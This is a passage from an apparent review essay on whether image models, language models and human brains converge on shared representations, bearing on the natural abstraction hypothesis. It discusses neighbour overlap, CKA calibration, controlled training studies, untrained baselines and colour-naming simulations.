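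Caption quality also affects the size of the gap. According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, neighbour overlap between separately trained image and text models exceeds 0.3 on sets with good captions, compared with around 0.5 for two models of the same modality. That image-text overlap is higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The agreement appears mainly in later layers, though it never peaks in the last one, and about 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions capture most of it.

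### Spanning trees as a test of larger structure

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour overlap, which is local and ignores distances, with measures such as CKA, which are global and depend on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes both the scale and the use of distances at once. It uses the minimum spanning tree to get a measure that covers the whole set but still ignores exact distances.

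Building a spanning tree means going through all possible links between items, from shortest to longest, and adding each one unless it would join items that are already connected. For the three trees and three vehicles, this gives two links among the trees, two among the vehicles and one between the groups. The overlap between two models is the share of links that their spanning trees have in common.

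After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. Across the pairs, this measure correlated with neighbour overlap at 0.968. You et al. conclude that the models share relational structure across the whole set, not only in small neighbourhoods.

They then gradually required distances to match as well. Each shared link received the weight $e^{-|\log(D_1/D_2)|/\tau}$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling. The setting $\tau$ controls strictness and is unrelated to the calibration threshold. A link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps 91% of its weight at $\tau = 1$, 39% at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost none at $\tau = 0.01$.

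| Strictness $\tau$ | Neighbour agreement remaining | Spanning-tree agreement remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter requirement must lower the scores, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The advantage of larger models also shrank, for both neighbours and spanning trees, which is more informative. Video and text models behaved the same way. This supports the view that models converge more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

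The argument for structure across the whole set is weaker, because a spanning tree must contain the link from every item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up 84% to 85% of each spanning tree and about 88% of the links that two models shared. Spanning-tree overlap and neighbour overlap therefore largely count the same thing, so the correlation between them is unsurprising.

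The remaining links, which bridge clusters, are the ones that could reveal larger structure. Their overlap exceeded chance in 93% of pairs at one depth and in all pairs at another, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it increases with model size. Image and text models thus seem to share a little structure beyond nearest neighbours, but nobody has shown that they are converging on more of it.

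### How calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration removed the global trend. Their objection concerns the search over layers, because the layers that agree most are not necessarily the ones with the highest chance level.

Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, while another pair has a CKA of 0.45 that is entirely due to chance. The highest score is 0.50 before shuffling, from the first pair, and about 0.45 after shuffling, from the second. The calibrated score is therefore $(0.50-0.45)/(1-0.45) \approx 0.09$. If the researcher had chosen the first pair in advance, the calibrated score would have been 0.44. If larger models have layers with higher chance levels, their calibrated scores can fall even while their best layers become more similar.

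Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models, where 1 means that CKA always rises with model size.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibrating the highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
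| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Chance levels grew at least as fast as the raw scores in the first three families but more slowly in Pythia. When the researchers instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families.

This casts doubt on the loss of global convergence but doesn't establish that convergence exists. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA comparisons include only three sizes each, too few for a significant result. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating every pair of layers before choosing the best would preserve the LLaMA trend, but this also reversed it. Gröger and colleagues' procedure is still the right one for testing whether the highest of many scores could be due to chance, but it is less suitable for measuring how much two networks agree.

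How researchers prepare the data is a more basic choice and may matter even more. Like the 2024 study, Shi and colleagues normally limited extreme values in the representations before scaling every vector to the same length. When they skipped the first step, the trends for BLOOMZ at middle depth changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, meaning that larger models agreed less with vision on both measures. This result covers one model family at one depth, but it means that even the trend in neighbour overlap, which every group had reproduced on the original benchmark, can depend on data preparation.

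### How much of the collapse is a change of scale

Shi and colleagues respond to the experiment with 15 million pairs by arguing that a lower score in a larger collection need not mean that the earlier agreement was false, because the ten nearest neighbours lie closer together and the models are therefore compared over shorter distances. When they repeated the experiment with between 256 and 16,384 photographs, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew.

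Their estimates imply that each doubling of the set multiplied the overlap by about 0.67 between vision and language models, 0.86 between two vision models, and 0.99 between two copies of a language model trained from different random starts. If the overlap were due to chance alone, each doubling would halve it. As Koepke and colleagues had found, scores barely changed when the number of neighbours grew with the set.

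I would not call this a refutation, if the question is what the models share.

The score falls faster for images and text than for two vision models, and a change of scale doesn't explain that difference, though it does explain why the score can fall. The difference is Koepke and colleagues' main evidence, and the new experiment reproduces it. The two groups also agree that comparing a fixed number of neighbours tests finer distinctions in a larger set. They disagree mainly about whether to call the result a collapse of the evidence or two correct measurements at different scales.

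### Which results stand, and what they imply for natural categories

No group disputes that separately trained image and text networks share far more neighbours than chance would produce, or that networks of the same modality agree much more. The finding that agreement between images and text falls faster at fine scales also looks secure, since two groups found it with different collections. Researchers have not settled whether whole layouts become more alike as models grow, or whether the strongest language models are still becoming more similar to vision models.

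The coarse agreement is encouraging but limited evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Models that learn from pixels and models that learn from words both tend to place trees near trees and vehicles near vehicles, as we would expect if such groups reflect regularities in the world. But people selected the pictures and wrote most of the text, and their shared naming habits are probably strongest for broad categories. Tests that use ImageNet's labels also cannot reveal alternative ways of dividing up the pictures.

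The fine-grained disagreement is evidence against the idea that any rich modality leads to the same representation. It is weaker evidence against natural latents, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not require both learners to group things by the same latent. A language model given a detailed caption might encode a car's pose and still place the car near others of the same make. A defender could add that only the make is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, because it can be recovered from many photographs of the car, while the pose is specific to one photograph.

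Neighbour overlap cannot test that reply because it measures which distinctions dominate a representation, not which ones it contains. Researchers could do better with linear probes, checking whether the make can be read from both kinds of model across many photographs and descriptions, and whether the same is true of fine distinctions that people have no words for.

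## Changing architecture, objective or training data one at a time

Most of the image and text networks that researchers compare are public models that differ in many ways at once. For example, a model trained on pictures with captions usually has more weights and more training pictures than one trained to name objects. If it resembles a language model or a human brain more closely, the captions, the extra weights or the extra pictures could be the reason.

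Suppose that training on varied pictures raises a network's similarity to the brain from 0.30 to 0.35, and that using captions instead of labels makes no difference. A researcher downloads ten networks trained with captions, all on varied pictures, and ten trained with labels, only two of them on varied pictures. The averages are 0.35 and 0.31, so captions seem to help. Comparing only the networks trained on varied pictures gives 0.35 for both kinds. But if none of the label-trained networks had been trained on varied pictures, no statistical correction could separate the two factors.

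Researchers can isolate one factor by finding existing models that differ only in that factor or by training new ones. Training gives better control but is expensive, so studies that train their own models tend to cover few designs. Factors can also interact. For instance, captions might help a large network but not a small one, so a comparison at a single size could mislead. Factorial studies test combinations of factors to detect such interactions.

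### Using networks to ask why brains have a property

Neuroscientists use the same approach to explain the human brain, which they cannot retrain. They optimise networks for different tasks and check which networks develop a property that the brain has. If only networks optimised for one task develop it, the demands of that task may explain why the brain has it.

*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* applies this to a bias towards animals that earlier work had found in the front part of the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise things. The researchers fine-tuned one network towards an animal bias and another towards an object bias, and compared both with the brain activity of 16 people. In the front part of the region, the animal-biased network's similarities correlated with the brain's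 at 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the object-biased network and 0.08 for a standard ImageNet network. The animal-biased network had no such advantage further back.

This reasoning can fail because several optimisations may produce the same property. For example, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, a network trained on ImageNet with a general contrastive objective developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. The existence of brain areas that respond mainly to faces therefore doesn't show that the brain needed a separate objective for recognising them.

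CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions, predicts activity in human visual cortex well. Even pure language models can predict responses to pictures, and these results led some researchers to suggest that language shapes human vision. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues applied the same procedures to non-human primates in *Monkey See, Model Knew* and found that language models predict their visual responses too. Monkeys have no language, so something else must explain the match, at least in monkeys.

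This weakness is a problem for explaining the brain, but it could support the natural abstraction hypothesis. If many different objectives lead to the same category, the category does not depend on any one of them.

### Architecture, objective and image diet against the human brain

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) ran the largest controlled comparison with human vision, reported in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. They chose 224 public models to compare groups that differed mainly in one property, and measured how well each model predicted brain activity recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow.

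Researchers usually measure such predictions with an encoding score. They show the same pictures to people and to a network, and fit a linear formula that predicts the response of each voxel (a small volume of brain) from the network's vector. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses to new pictures. A score of 1 would be perfect, but noise in the recordings keeps real scores far lower.

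An earlier version of the study, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, reports that convolutional networks and transformers predicted the brain almost equally well when other factors were held constant. The same was true of networks trained only on pictures and networks trained to match pictures with language. According to the summary of the published results in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), the variety of pictures a network learned from, its "visual diet", had the most consistent influence.

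The similar scores for different architectures are evidence that the match with the brain does not depend on one particular wiring plan. They are weaker evidence that the networks represent pictures in the same way, because two networks can predict a voxel equally well from different features. Selecting existing models also leaves some differences uncontrolled, such as details of the training procedure.

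In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) searched hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data for those that the networks share. The dimensions that appeared across many networks also best matched human brain activity. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

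This shows more than equal scores would, because it identifies features that persist when the design changes. However, fewer than ten dimensions can capture only broad distinctions, much like the three directions on which Koepke and colleagues found that image and text models agree most. The networks and the people also share a human viewpoint, so the universal dimensions could partly reflect how people photograph the world.

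### Size, training and image type in one family of networks

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, argue that earlier work relied too much on pretrained networks. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, from scratch, varying size, amount of training and type of image while keeping the objective and general architecture the same. They compared the networks with fMRI recordings of eight people, who each viewed 10,000 scenes, and with magnetic recordings of four people, which show the timing of brain activity more precisely than fMRI does.

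Training raised the average encoding score of the biggest network, which had 7 billion parameters, from 0.03 to 0.09. After training, its score at the best voxel was 0.45. The network reached half of its final average after about 2% of its training. The match with early visual areas developed first, and the match with the prefrontal cortex, which contributes to planning and decisions, developed last.

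Network size mattered less. Four smaller networks, with 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters, scored 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107. A roughly 50-fold increase in parameters added only 0.011, mostly in higher-level areas. The largest network's score of 0.09 is lower than all four of these, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

To test the effect of image type, the researchers trained three copies of the 300-million-parameter network on 10 million images each. One copy learned from ordinary photographs (from Instagram, street views and ImageNet), another from satellite pictures, and the third from fluorescence microscope images of cells. All three became more similar to the brain during training, but the network trained on ordinary photographs finished with the highest score in both early visual and prefrontal areas.

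The improvement from satellite and cell images is the more interesting result for natural abstractions. Training on images of fluorescent cells made a network somewhat more similar to a human brain, even though people don't grow up seeing such images. Raugel and colleagues suggest that different environments share simple statistical regularities, which are enough to start building early visual representations. For example, cells, cities and forests all have boundaries between regions of different brightness.

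The advantage of ordinary photographs is harder to interpret, because the people in the scanner also viewed ordinary scenes and objects. The satellite network may have scored lower because human brains develop from ground-level views, as Raugel and colleagues suggest, or because it wasn't trained on pictures like those in the test. Showing people satellite images in the scanner would help separate these explanations. If the photograph network still predicted their brain activity better, its advantage could not come from training on pictures like those in the test.

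The design is also not fully factorial, because the researchers trained only one size of network on satellite and cell images. The study therefore cannot show whether a larger network would narrow the gap between satellite images and photographs. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict that it would, since a more capable learner should depend less on its viewpoint.

### Video from a child's head camera

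Photographers choose what to put in a picture, so one might prefer to train networks on video from a camera worn by a child. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* suggests SAYCam, a collection of such recordings from infants, as more realistic training data than ImageNet. It also gives a reason to expect different results from SAYCam. Human visual cortex has large areas that respond to bodies, but the network trained on ImageNet developed very few such units, possibly because ImageNet contains too little variety in body poses and social interaction.

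Training the same architecture with the same objective on photographs and on video from a child's view could test that explanation. If the network trained on the video developed more units for bodies, the photographs would be the likely reason the original network lacked them. If a network also learned usable categories such as "ball" or "cup" from the video alone, that would show that a learner can find objects without anyone selecting and framing pictures of them.

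If a network learned categories from video recorded by a camera worn by a child, that would not show that the categories belong to the world independently of the child. No one composes the shots, but the child's body aims the camera. A child who wants a cup turns towards it, picks it up and brings it close, so the cup fills the picture and appears from several sides. The camera rarely records the ceiling this closely or from as many angles. Adults also hold toys in front of children and put dangerous things out of reach. The network could therefore form a category for small objects that hands can turn over because the child who recorded the video has hands.

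A better comparison would add other cameras to the same rooms, such as one fixed to a wall and one on a robot that moves without regard to objects, because more hours of the same kind of video would not solve this problem. A category that networks formed from all three cameras' video would not depend on the child's movements or viewpoint, but it could still depend on how people furnished the rooms.

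Researchers can also remove a regularity from the training data while leaving everything else unchanged. For example, they can train a network on pictures in which all the faces are blurred. If the network still developed units that respond to faces, those units would have to rely on other regularities in the data or on the network's architecture.

### Whether similarity carries over to new pictures

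Changing the pictures used to compare networks can also change how similar the networks appear. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured this for 64 vision models and 23 datasets, which included everyday objects, flowers, aircraft, satellite images and medical scans. They calculated the CKA of every pair of models on each dataset, then how strongly these scores correlated between datasets.

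A high correlation means that the same pairs are relatively similar on both datasets, even if all the scores change. Suppose three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on flowers and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on medical scans. The correlation is exactly 1, even though every pair scores 0.4 lower on the scans. The correlation therefore measures whether comparisons between pairs generalise across datasets, not how similar the models are.

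Across all models, the average correlation between datasets was 0.756. The objective had the clearest influence. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent, while those between image-text models and models trained on labels were the least consistent. Whether a model was convolutional or a transformer made little difference, and size had a modest effect.

Models in this collection that had different objectives often also had different training data. None of the 14 image-text models learned from ImageNet, and all the models that learned from its larger version, with about 21,000 categories, used labels. The pattern persisted when Ciernik and colleagues checked six models that combined three objectives with two architectures, but the training data still varied. The contrast between self-supervised and label-trained models is more convincing because most models of both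 kinds learned from the 1,000-category version of ImageNet.

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a network's features to particular human categories, and that these features transfer poorly to pictures without those categories. If so, agreement between label-trained networks on everyday photographs is a poor guide to how they would represent other kinds of images. Another possible explanation they mention is that the layers they took from self-supervised models are further from the output and so less specialised.

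A smaller experiment tested the effect of training data by comparing four convolutional architectures trained with labels on ImageNet with the same four trained with labels on the scenes of Places365. Similarities among the scene-trained networks were more consistent across datasets than those among the ImageNet networks. Narrower data may leave fewer ways to solve the task, so consistency can come from specialisation rather than from a better representation of the world. However, each correlation within a group rests on only six numbers, because four networks form six pairs.

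The study also suggests that better models are more alike only on some datasets. On datasets with one kind of subject, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. ImageNet's pictures have varied backgrounds, which may give models several ways to identify an object. A model could recognise a boat by its shape or by the water around it, whereas two species of flower may differ in only a few details. A broad range of subjects is therefore not enough on its own to make models' representations similar.

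### What the wiring provides before learning

An untrained network shows what the architecture contributes on its own. The largest network of Raugel and colleagues scored 0.03 before training, a third of its final score. But the encoding formula also does some learning and can pick out whatever useful information survives in the random network's output, so the score doesn't mean that a third of the trained representation was present from the start. The order in which the layers matched brain responses over time did come from training. Before training, the deepest layers best predicted the earliest responses, and afterwards the pattern was reversed.

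Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested nine architectures with and without training, using 62 pictures of objects. They compared the similarities between pictures in each network with those in the human inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They also tested the effect of fitting each network to the brain data by reweighting its main directions of variation. After training and fitting, all the networks predicted this region well. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *scaling brain models*, treat the mapping from network to brain as something researchers can scale, along with pretraining and fine-tuning on brain data.

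An untrained transformer's score may also understate how well other architectures can do without training. Convolutional networks, for example, have a built-in assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears, so an untrained one might match visual cortex better than an untrained transformer does.

Such a match would be hard to classify as either learner structure or world structure, because an architecture is part of the learner but can reflect regularities of the world that the learner never had to discover. Engineers adopted convolution because nearby pixels tend to belong together and objects can appear anywhere in a picture. Evolution may have shaped the visual cortex in response to the same facts.

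Comparing language models with untrained baselines can change how much size appears to improve their match to the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies, several of which found that larger models predict brain activity better. But larger models also have longer vectors, which give the encoding formula more inputs for its predictions. When Lin's group compared trained models with untrained ones that had the same architecture and vector length, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that the overall evidence supports a link between scale and similarity to the brain. That seems too confident unless the other studies included the same control.

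### When untrained language models agree more than trained ones

Untrained models can score higher than trained ones on measures of representational similarity. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. For each problem, they took the vector at the last token of the prompt. The average CKA between the 14 main models was 0.612, while untrained versions scored 0.864. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and both were far above the chance level of less than 0.01.

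Usama and Chang conclude that much of the observed convergence comes from the architecture and that training makes models less alike. The second conclusion is correct in that their scores fell, but the first is less well supported because untrained networks also share their inputs. In an untrained transformer, attention tends to spread almost evenly over the prompt, so the last vector is roughly a mixture of random vectors for all the words. Two prompts that share many words will have similar mixtures, whatever the random weights are. Two untrained networks could therefore agree closely because both preserve the overlap in wording.

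Training can lead a network to discard this overlap. The network might instead represent two problems similarly because they require the same calculation. Two trained networks that agreed only moderately on this grouping could have a lower CKA than the untrained pair, yet their agreement would be more informative about what they had learned. Subtracting one score from the other would hide this, because agreement before and after training can concern different features.

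The trained score also depends heavily on which layers the researchers measure. In other parts of the same study, trained models had an average CKA of 0.944 in their middle layers, 0.875 in layers before a probe could detect whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in layers after that point. A fair baseline would compare trained and untrained networks at each depth. The existing comparison still shows that a high CKA between language models is not, by itself, evidence that they have learned the same thing.

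Models' representations were not reliably more similar on problems that more of the models solved, either. Their CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has fewer correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but the contrast between mathematics and the other problems resembles the one between ImageNet and flowers.

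### Moving an internal state from one model to another

If two models represent information in related ways, it should be possible to translate one model's internal state into a state the other can use. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested this with Qwen2, Phi-3, Mistral and FLAN-T5. The first three predict each word from the words before it, whereas FLAN-T5 has an encoder that also uses the words that follow.

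The study includes an untrained baseline for one pair, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, in the middle layers:

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

CKA is again much higher without training, but neighbour overlap is higher with training, contrary to Usama and Chang's result. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low trained CKA to a few dimensions with very large values, which dominate the calculation. Usama and Chang compared long problems at their last token, whereas Cárdenas Piepereit averaged over the tokens of words and short concepts, leaving less shared wording for an untrained network to preserve. Either difference could explain the conflicting neighbour results.

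A more specific test checked whether pairs of related concepts were closer together than chance would predict. They were at every layer tested in trained Qwen2, and at the first and last layers in trained FLAN-T5. None of the 20 tests on untrained versions of these two models found a significant effect. We can learn more about what training adds by testing for a particular grouping than by computing an overall similarity score.

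Cárdenas Piepereit then trained a small network to translate the state of one model into that of another. For the three pairs without FLAN-T5, the translated state for a new question was closer to the correct state than to any of 19 others in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Translation from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 succeeded in only 5% of cases, the same as chance.

The last experiment inserted a translated state into the receiving model while it generated text. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, the output matched the original question in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), and in none when the inserted state came from a different question. The two transfers into Mistral failed. Even the successful transfer preserved only the rough topic. For example, a state from a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle.

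These results give a reason to distinguish similar layouts from interchangeable ones, but they are preliminary. AI agents wrote the code and drafted the paper under one author's direction, and the 30 trials used only ten questions. FLAN-T5 also differs from the other models in its training data and objective, so its failure cannot be attributed to its architecture alone.

### Which factor matters depends on the measure

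The strongest evidence suggests that how well a model predicts human visual cortex depends mostly on its training and the choice of pictures, less on its size, and little on its broad type of architecture. The objective matters most for whether similarities between vision models stay consistent across datasets, at least when the training data are diverse. Researchers have done less to vary such factors one at a time in language models.

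The results for the objective may differ partly because CKA depends more than encoding scores do on how strongly a network represents each feature. Suppose two networks both encode objects' shape and colour, which vary independently. One network represents shape ten times as strongly as colour, and the other does the reverse. Their CKA is only 0.02. A linear formula could still use either network to predict a voxel that responds to shape, because it can give a weak feature more weight. If a change of objective mainly alters how strongly features are represented, it would therefore have a large effect on CKA and a small one on encoding scores. Missing training data can remove a feature altogether, which would lower both.

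*Representation Biases* reports that networks tend to represent some features more strongly than others, for example because those features are simpler or more common in the data. These differences can distort comparisons between networks and brains.

Emphasis is unlikely to explain every disagreement. According to Ciernik and colleagues, Conwell's group found that training data may matter more than architecture, objective or similarity measure. By contrast, *Only Brains Align with Brains* describes a 2025 study by Tang's group in which a single objective, predicting how the world changes, gave high encoding scores across many brain areas. It also cites work by Sartzetaki's group, which found using RSA that objectives involving meaning were important for matching higher visual areas. These studies included different models, and none trained every combination of objective, architecture and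 data.

The small effect of architecture is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since it suggests that at least the broad features in these networks do not depend on one particular architecture. The effect of training data could mean that the networks' categories follow regularities in the world, as the hypothesis requires, or that they follow human choices about what to record. Training on satellite and cell images is the best attempt so far to separate these possibilities, because people did not frame those images from a human viewpoint. But the resulting networks still need a test on pictures and brains that does not favour ordinary photographs.

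## Altering or removing a sense: colour naming and sensory concepts

Most of the vision networks in the earlier comparisons learned from ordinary photographs, which record roughly the light that people can see. Colour is well suited to studying the effects of changing the sensor, because colour categories depend on the eye more obviously than a category like "tree" does. Wavelength also varies smoothly across the spectrum, so the light itself has no boundary between green and blue.

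### How similar colour names are across languages

Languages divide up colours differently, but they resemble one another more than chance would predict. The main evidence comes from the World Color Survey, whose interviewers asked speakers of 110 unwritten languages to name 330 coloured chips. Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*, describe how Kay and Regier measured the resemblance. They found the most representative chip for each colour word and placed it in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate the differences that people see. They then took every pair of languages $l$ and $l^*$, measured the distance from each word $c$ in one to the nearest word $c^*$ in the other, and added up the results:

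$$D = \sum_{l,\,l^*} \sum_{c \in l} \min_{c^* \in l^*} \text{distance}(c, c^*)$$

Suppose one language has words centred at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of the way around a circle of hues, and another has words at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The distances from each word to the nearest word in the other language are 0.1, 0 and 0.1 in both directions, so the dispersion $D$, which is their sum over both directions, is 0.4. Rotating the second language's words by 0.15 raises $D$ to 0.7.

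Kay and Regier made 1,000 artificial surveys by random turns of this kind. On average, these surveys were 1.14 times as dispersed as the real languages, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

### Populations with a human or a flat sensitivity curve

Baronchelli and colleagues tested whether one property of human eyesight could produce this much resemblance. The smallest difference in wavelength that people can detect, called the just-noticeable difference (JND), varies across the spectrum. The researchers simulated populations of 50 agents, some with the human JND curve and others with a constant JND of 0.0143 of the spectrum, the human average.

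Each agent starts with a single nameless category that covers the whole spectrum. The agents then repeatedly play a naming game:

1. Two random agents, a speaker and a hearer, receive a scene of two or more colours, which are always at least one JND apart. Only the speaker knows which colour is the topic.
2. If the topic shares a category with another colour in the scene, the speaker splits that category. Each part keeps the old names and gains a new one.
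3. The speaker says a name for the topic's category, choosing the one that last succeeded or, if the category is new, its new name.
4. The hearer picks a colour in the scene that belongs to a category with that name. The game fails if there is none.
5. If the hearer picks the topic, both agents delete all other names for the category. If not, the hearer learns the speaker's name for it.

At first, the agents create many narrow categories with competing names. Later, names spread to neighbouring categories, which merge. After about 10,000 games per agent, a population agrees on 90% to 100% of the pattern, which then remains stable for a long time.

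The researchers grouped the populations into "worlds" of 50, each roughly equivalent to a survey of 50 languages. Worlds with the flat curve were on average 1.14 times as dispersed as worlds with the human curve, and the randomised surveys were more dispersed than the real one by the same ratio. Changing the population size, the number of colours in a scene or the time of measurement altered the agreement with the survey by at most 10%.

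The human curve makes populations more alike because scenes can contain colours that are closer together where the agents' vision is sharper, so agents in every population need finer distinctions in the same parts of the spectrum. With a flat curve, vision is equally sharp across the spectrum, and each population's borders can fall anywhere. But even populations with the human curve end up with different patterns, and the resemblance shows only in statistics over many populations.

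Each population settled on roughly 10 to 20 names with either curve, so the small shared vocabulary came from the game. The sensor made different populations tend to place their categories similarly.

The simulated world contains no fruit, sky or sunlight, and the only human property it includes is the JND curve. Populations that never met still resembled one another as much as real languages do, because they shared a bias. The similarity of human colour names is therefore weak evidence that the categories exist outside human vision. The result does not rule out a contribution from the world, however, since the JND curve could itself be an adaptation to the colours of natural scenes. A match on one ratio also does not show whether the categories fall in the right places, although *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013) reports that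 an extended version of the game reproduced the order in which basic colour names emerge.

### Learned, inherited and negotiated categories

In earlier simulations, Steels and Belpaeme (2005, *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*) gave all agents the same colour vision and varied how they acquired categories. The agents perceived 1,269 colour chips through a standard model of an average human observer, which converts the reflected light into CIELAB values. They had to find a category that fitted one chip but not the other three in a scene.

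Some agents learned alone, adding or adjusting categories when they failed. Others inherited fixed categories, and after each generation the more successful half survived and left mutated copies. The researchers measured the average difference between agents' sets of categories, with 0 meaning the sets were identical.

| How agents acquired categories | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
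| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned alone | 9.2–9.8 | 10.1–11.3 |
| Inherited | 0.05–0.40 | 3.7–6.3 |

Both methods produced agents that did the task almost perfectly. But agents that learned alone developed different categories, despite having the same sensor, objective, architecture and supply of chips. Inheritance made the members of a population nearly identical, because successful genes spread, but separate populations still reached different solutions. The task had many equally good solutions, just as networks can use different frequencies for addition modulo a prime.

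Steels and Belpaeme also let agents adjust their categories according to whether a listener had understood them. They conclude that language can coordinate categories even when the colours in the environment form no clusters. When they used colours from real scenes, the structure of those colours constrained the categories, but they doubt that this structure alone can explain how a population comes to share them.

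Steels and Belpaeme gave all their agents identical perception, although human eyes vary. They cite estimates that 15% to 20% of Caucasian women have the genetic potential for a fourth type of colour receptor. Jameson objects, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, that their procedure omits much of this variation. Mixing agents with three and four receptor types would show whether a population can negotiate categories that some of its members perceive differently.

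### Efficient codes in a human colour space

Communication can also shape categories through a trade-off between precision and simplicity. Having more colour words lets speakers distinguish more shades but makes a language harder to use. Zaslavsky's group had found that human languages come close to the best possible compromise. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks would do the same without any explicit reward for simplicity.

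A speaker network received one of the survey's 330 chips and sent one of 1,024 possible words to a listener network. The listener then had to choose between that chip and another one. To measure efficiency, the researchers treated the speaker's meaning $M$ as a blurred patch of colours around the target. The complexity of a code is $I(M;W)$, the number of bits of information that the words $W$ carry about the meaning. Its accuracy is $I(U;W)$, the information that the words carry about the colours $U$. The best codes minimise

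$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(U;W)$$

where $\beta \geq 1$ sets the value of accuracy relative to simplicity. Four equally common words with sharp borders have a complexity of 2 bits, for example, while a separate word for each chip would need 8.4.

The networks' codes used 0.84 to 2.8 bits and were about as close to the theoretical limit as human languages are. They traded some success for simplicity. When the two chips had to be at least as far apart as the median pair, the best networks used 2.68 bits and succeeded 98.8% of the time, whereas a code from a standard clustering method could succeed every time with 3.75 bits.

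Using discrete words pushed the networks towards simpler codes. When the researchers let the networks exchange more continuous signals during training, the codes became more complex and eventually less efficient. Giving the speaker more capacity did not make its code more complex, and with fully discrete words it made the code simpler. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming does not depend on biological constraints specific to humans.

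That conclusion seems right for efficiency but not for the categories themselves. The networks received colours as CIELAB coordinates, and the researchers used CIELAB distances both to choose the pairs of chips and to define the blur in the speaker's meaning. An efficient code for an animal with different receptors would presumably have different category borders. Later simulations also rely on human data. For instance, the agents in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* take their colour frequencies and visual noise from earlier research on human colour naming.

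Even within the human colour space, efficiency alone does not determine the categories. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) shows that many highly efficient naming systems do not resemble human ones, and describes those of Chaabouni's networks as deviating from human systems. Networks developed more human-like systems when they communicated and each generation also learned its system from the previous one. The results were less clear with only communication or only learning across generations. So the way a naming system is passed on can favour some efficient categories over others, even when the sensor stays the same.

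### Colour categories from recognising objects

Colour categories could also arise without communication about colour. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) looked for them in a convolutional network trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs (*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*).

They adapted a method from research on pigeons. They froze the network, replaced its final layer and trained the new layer to sort coloured words on a grey background into four to nine classes, each covering a narrow band of hues. They then tested the network on the whole spectrum to find where it switched from one class to the next, and repeated this 900 times, shifting the training bands. The borders should move with the bands if the network represented hue smoothly, and stay in place if it represented hue in categories.

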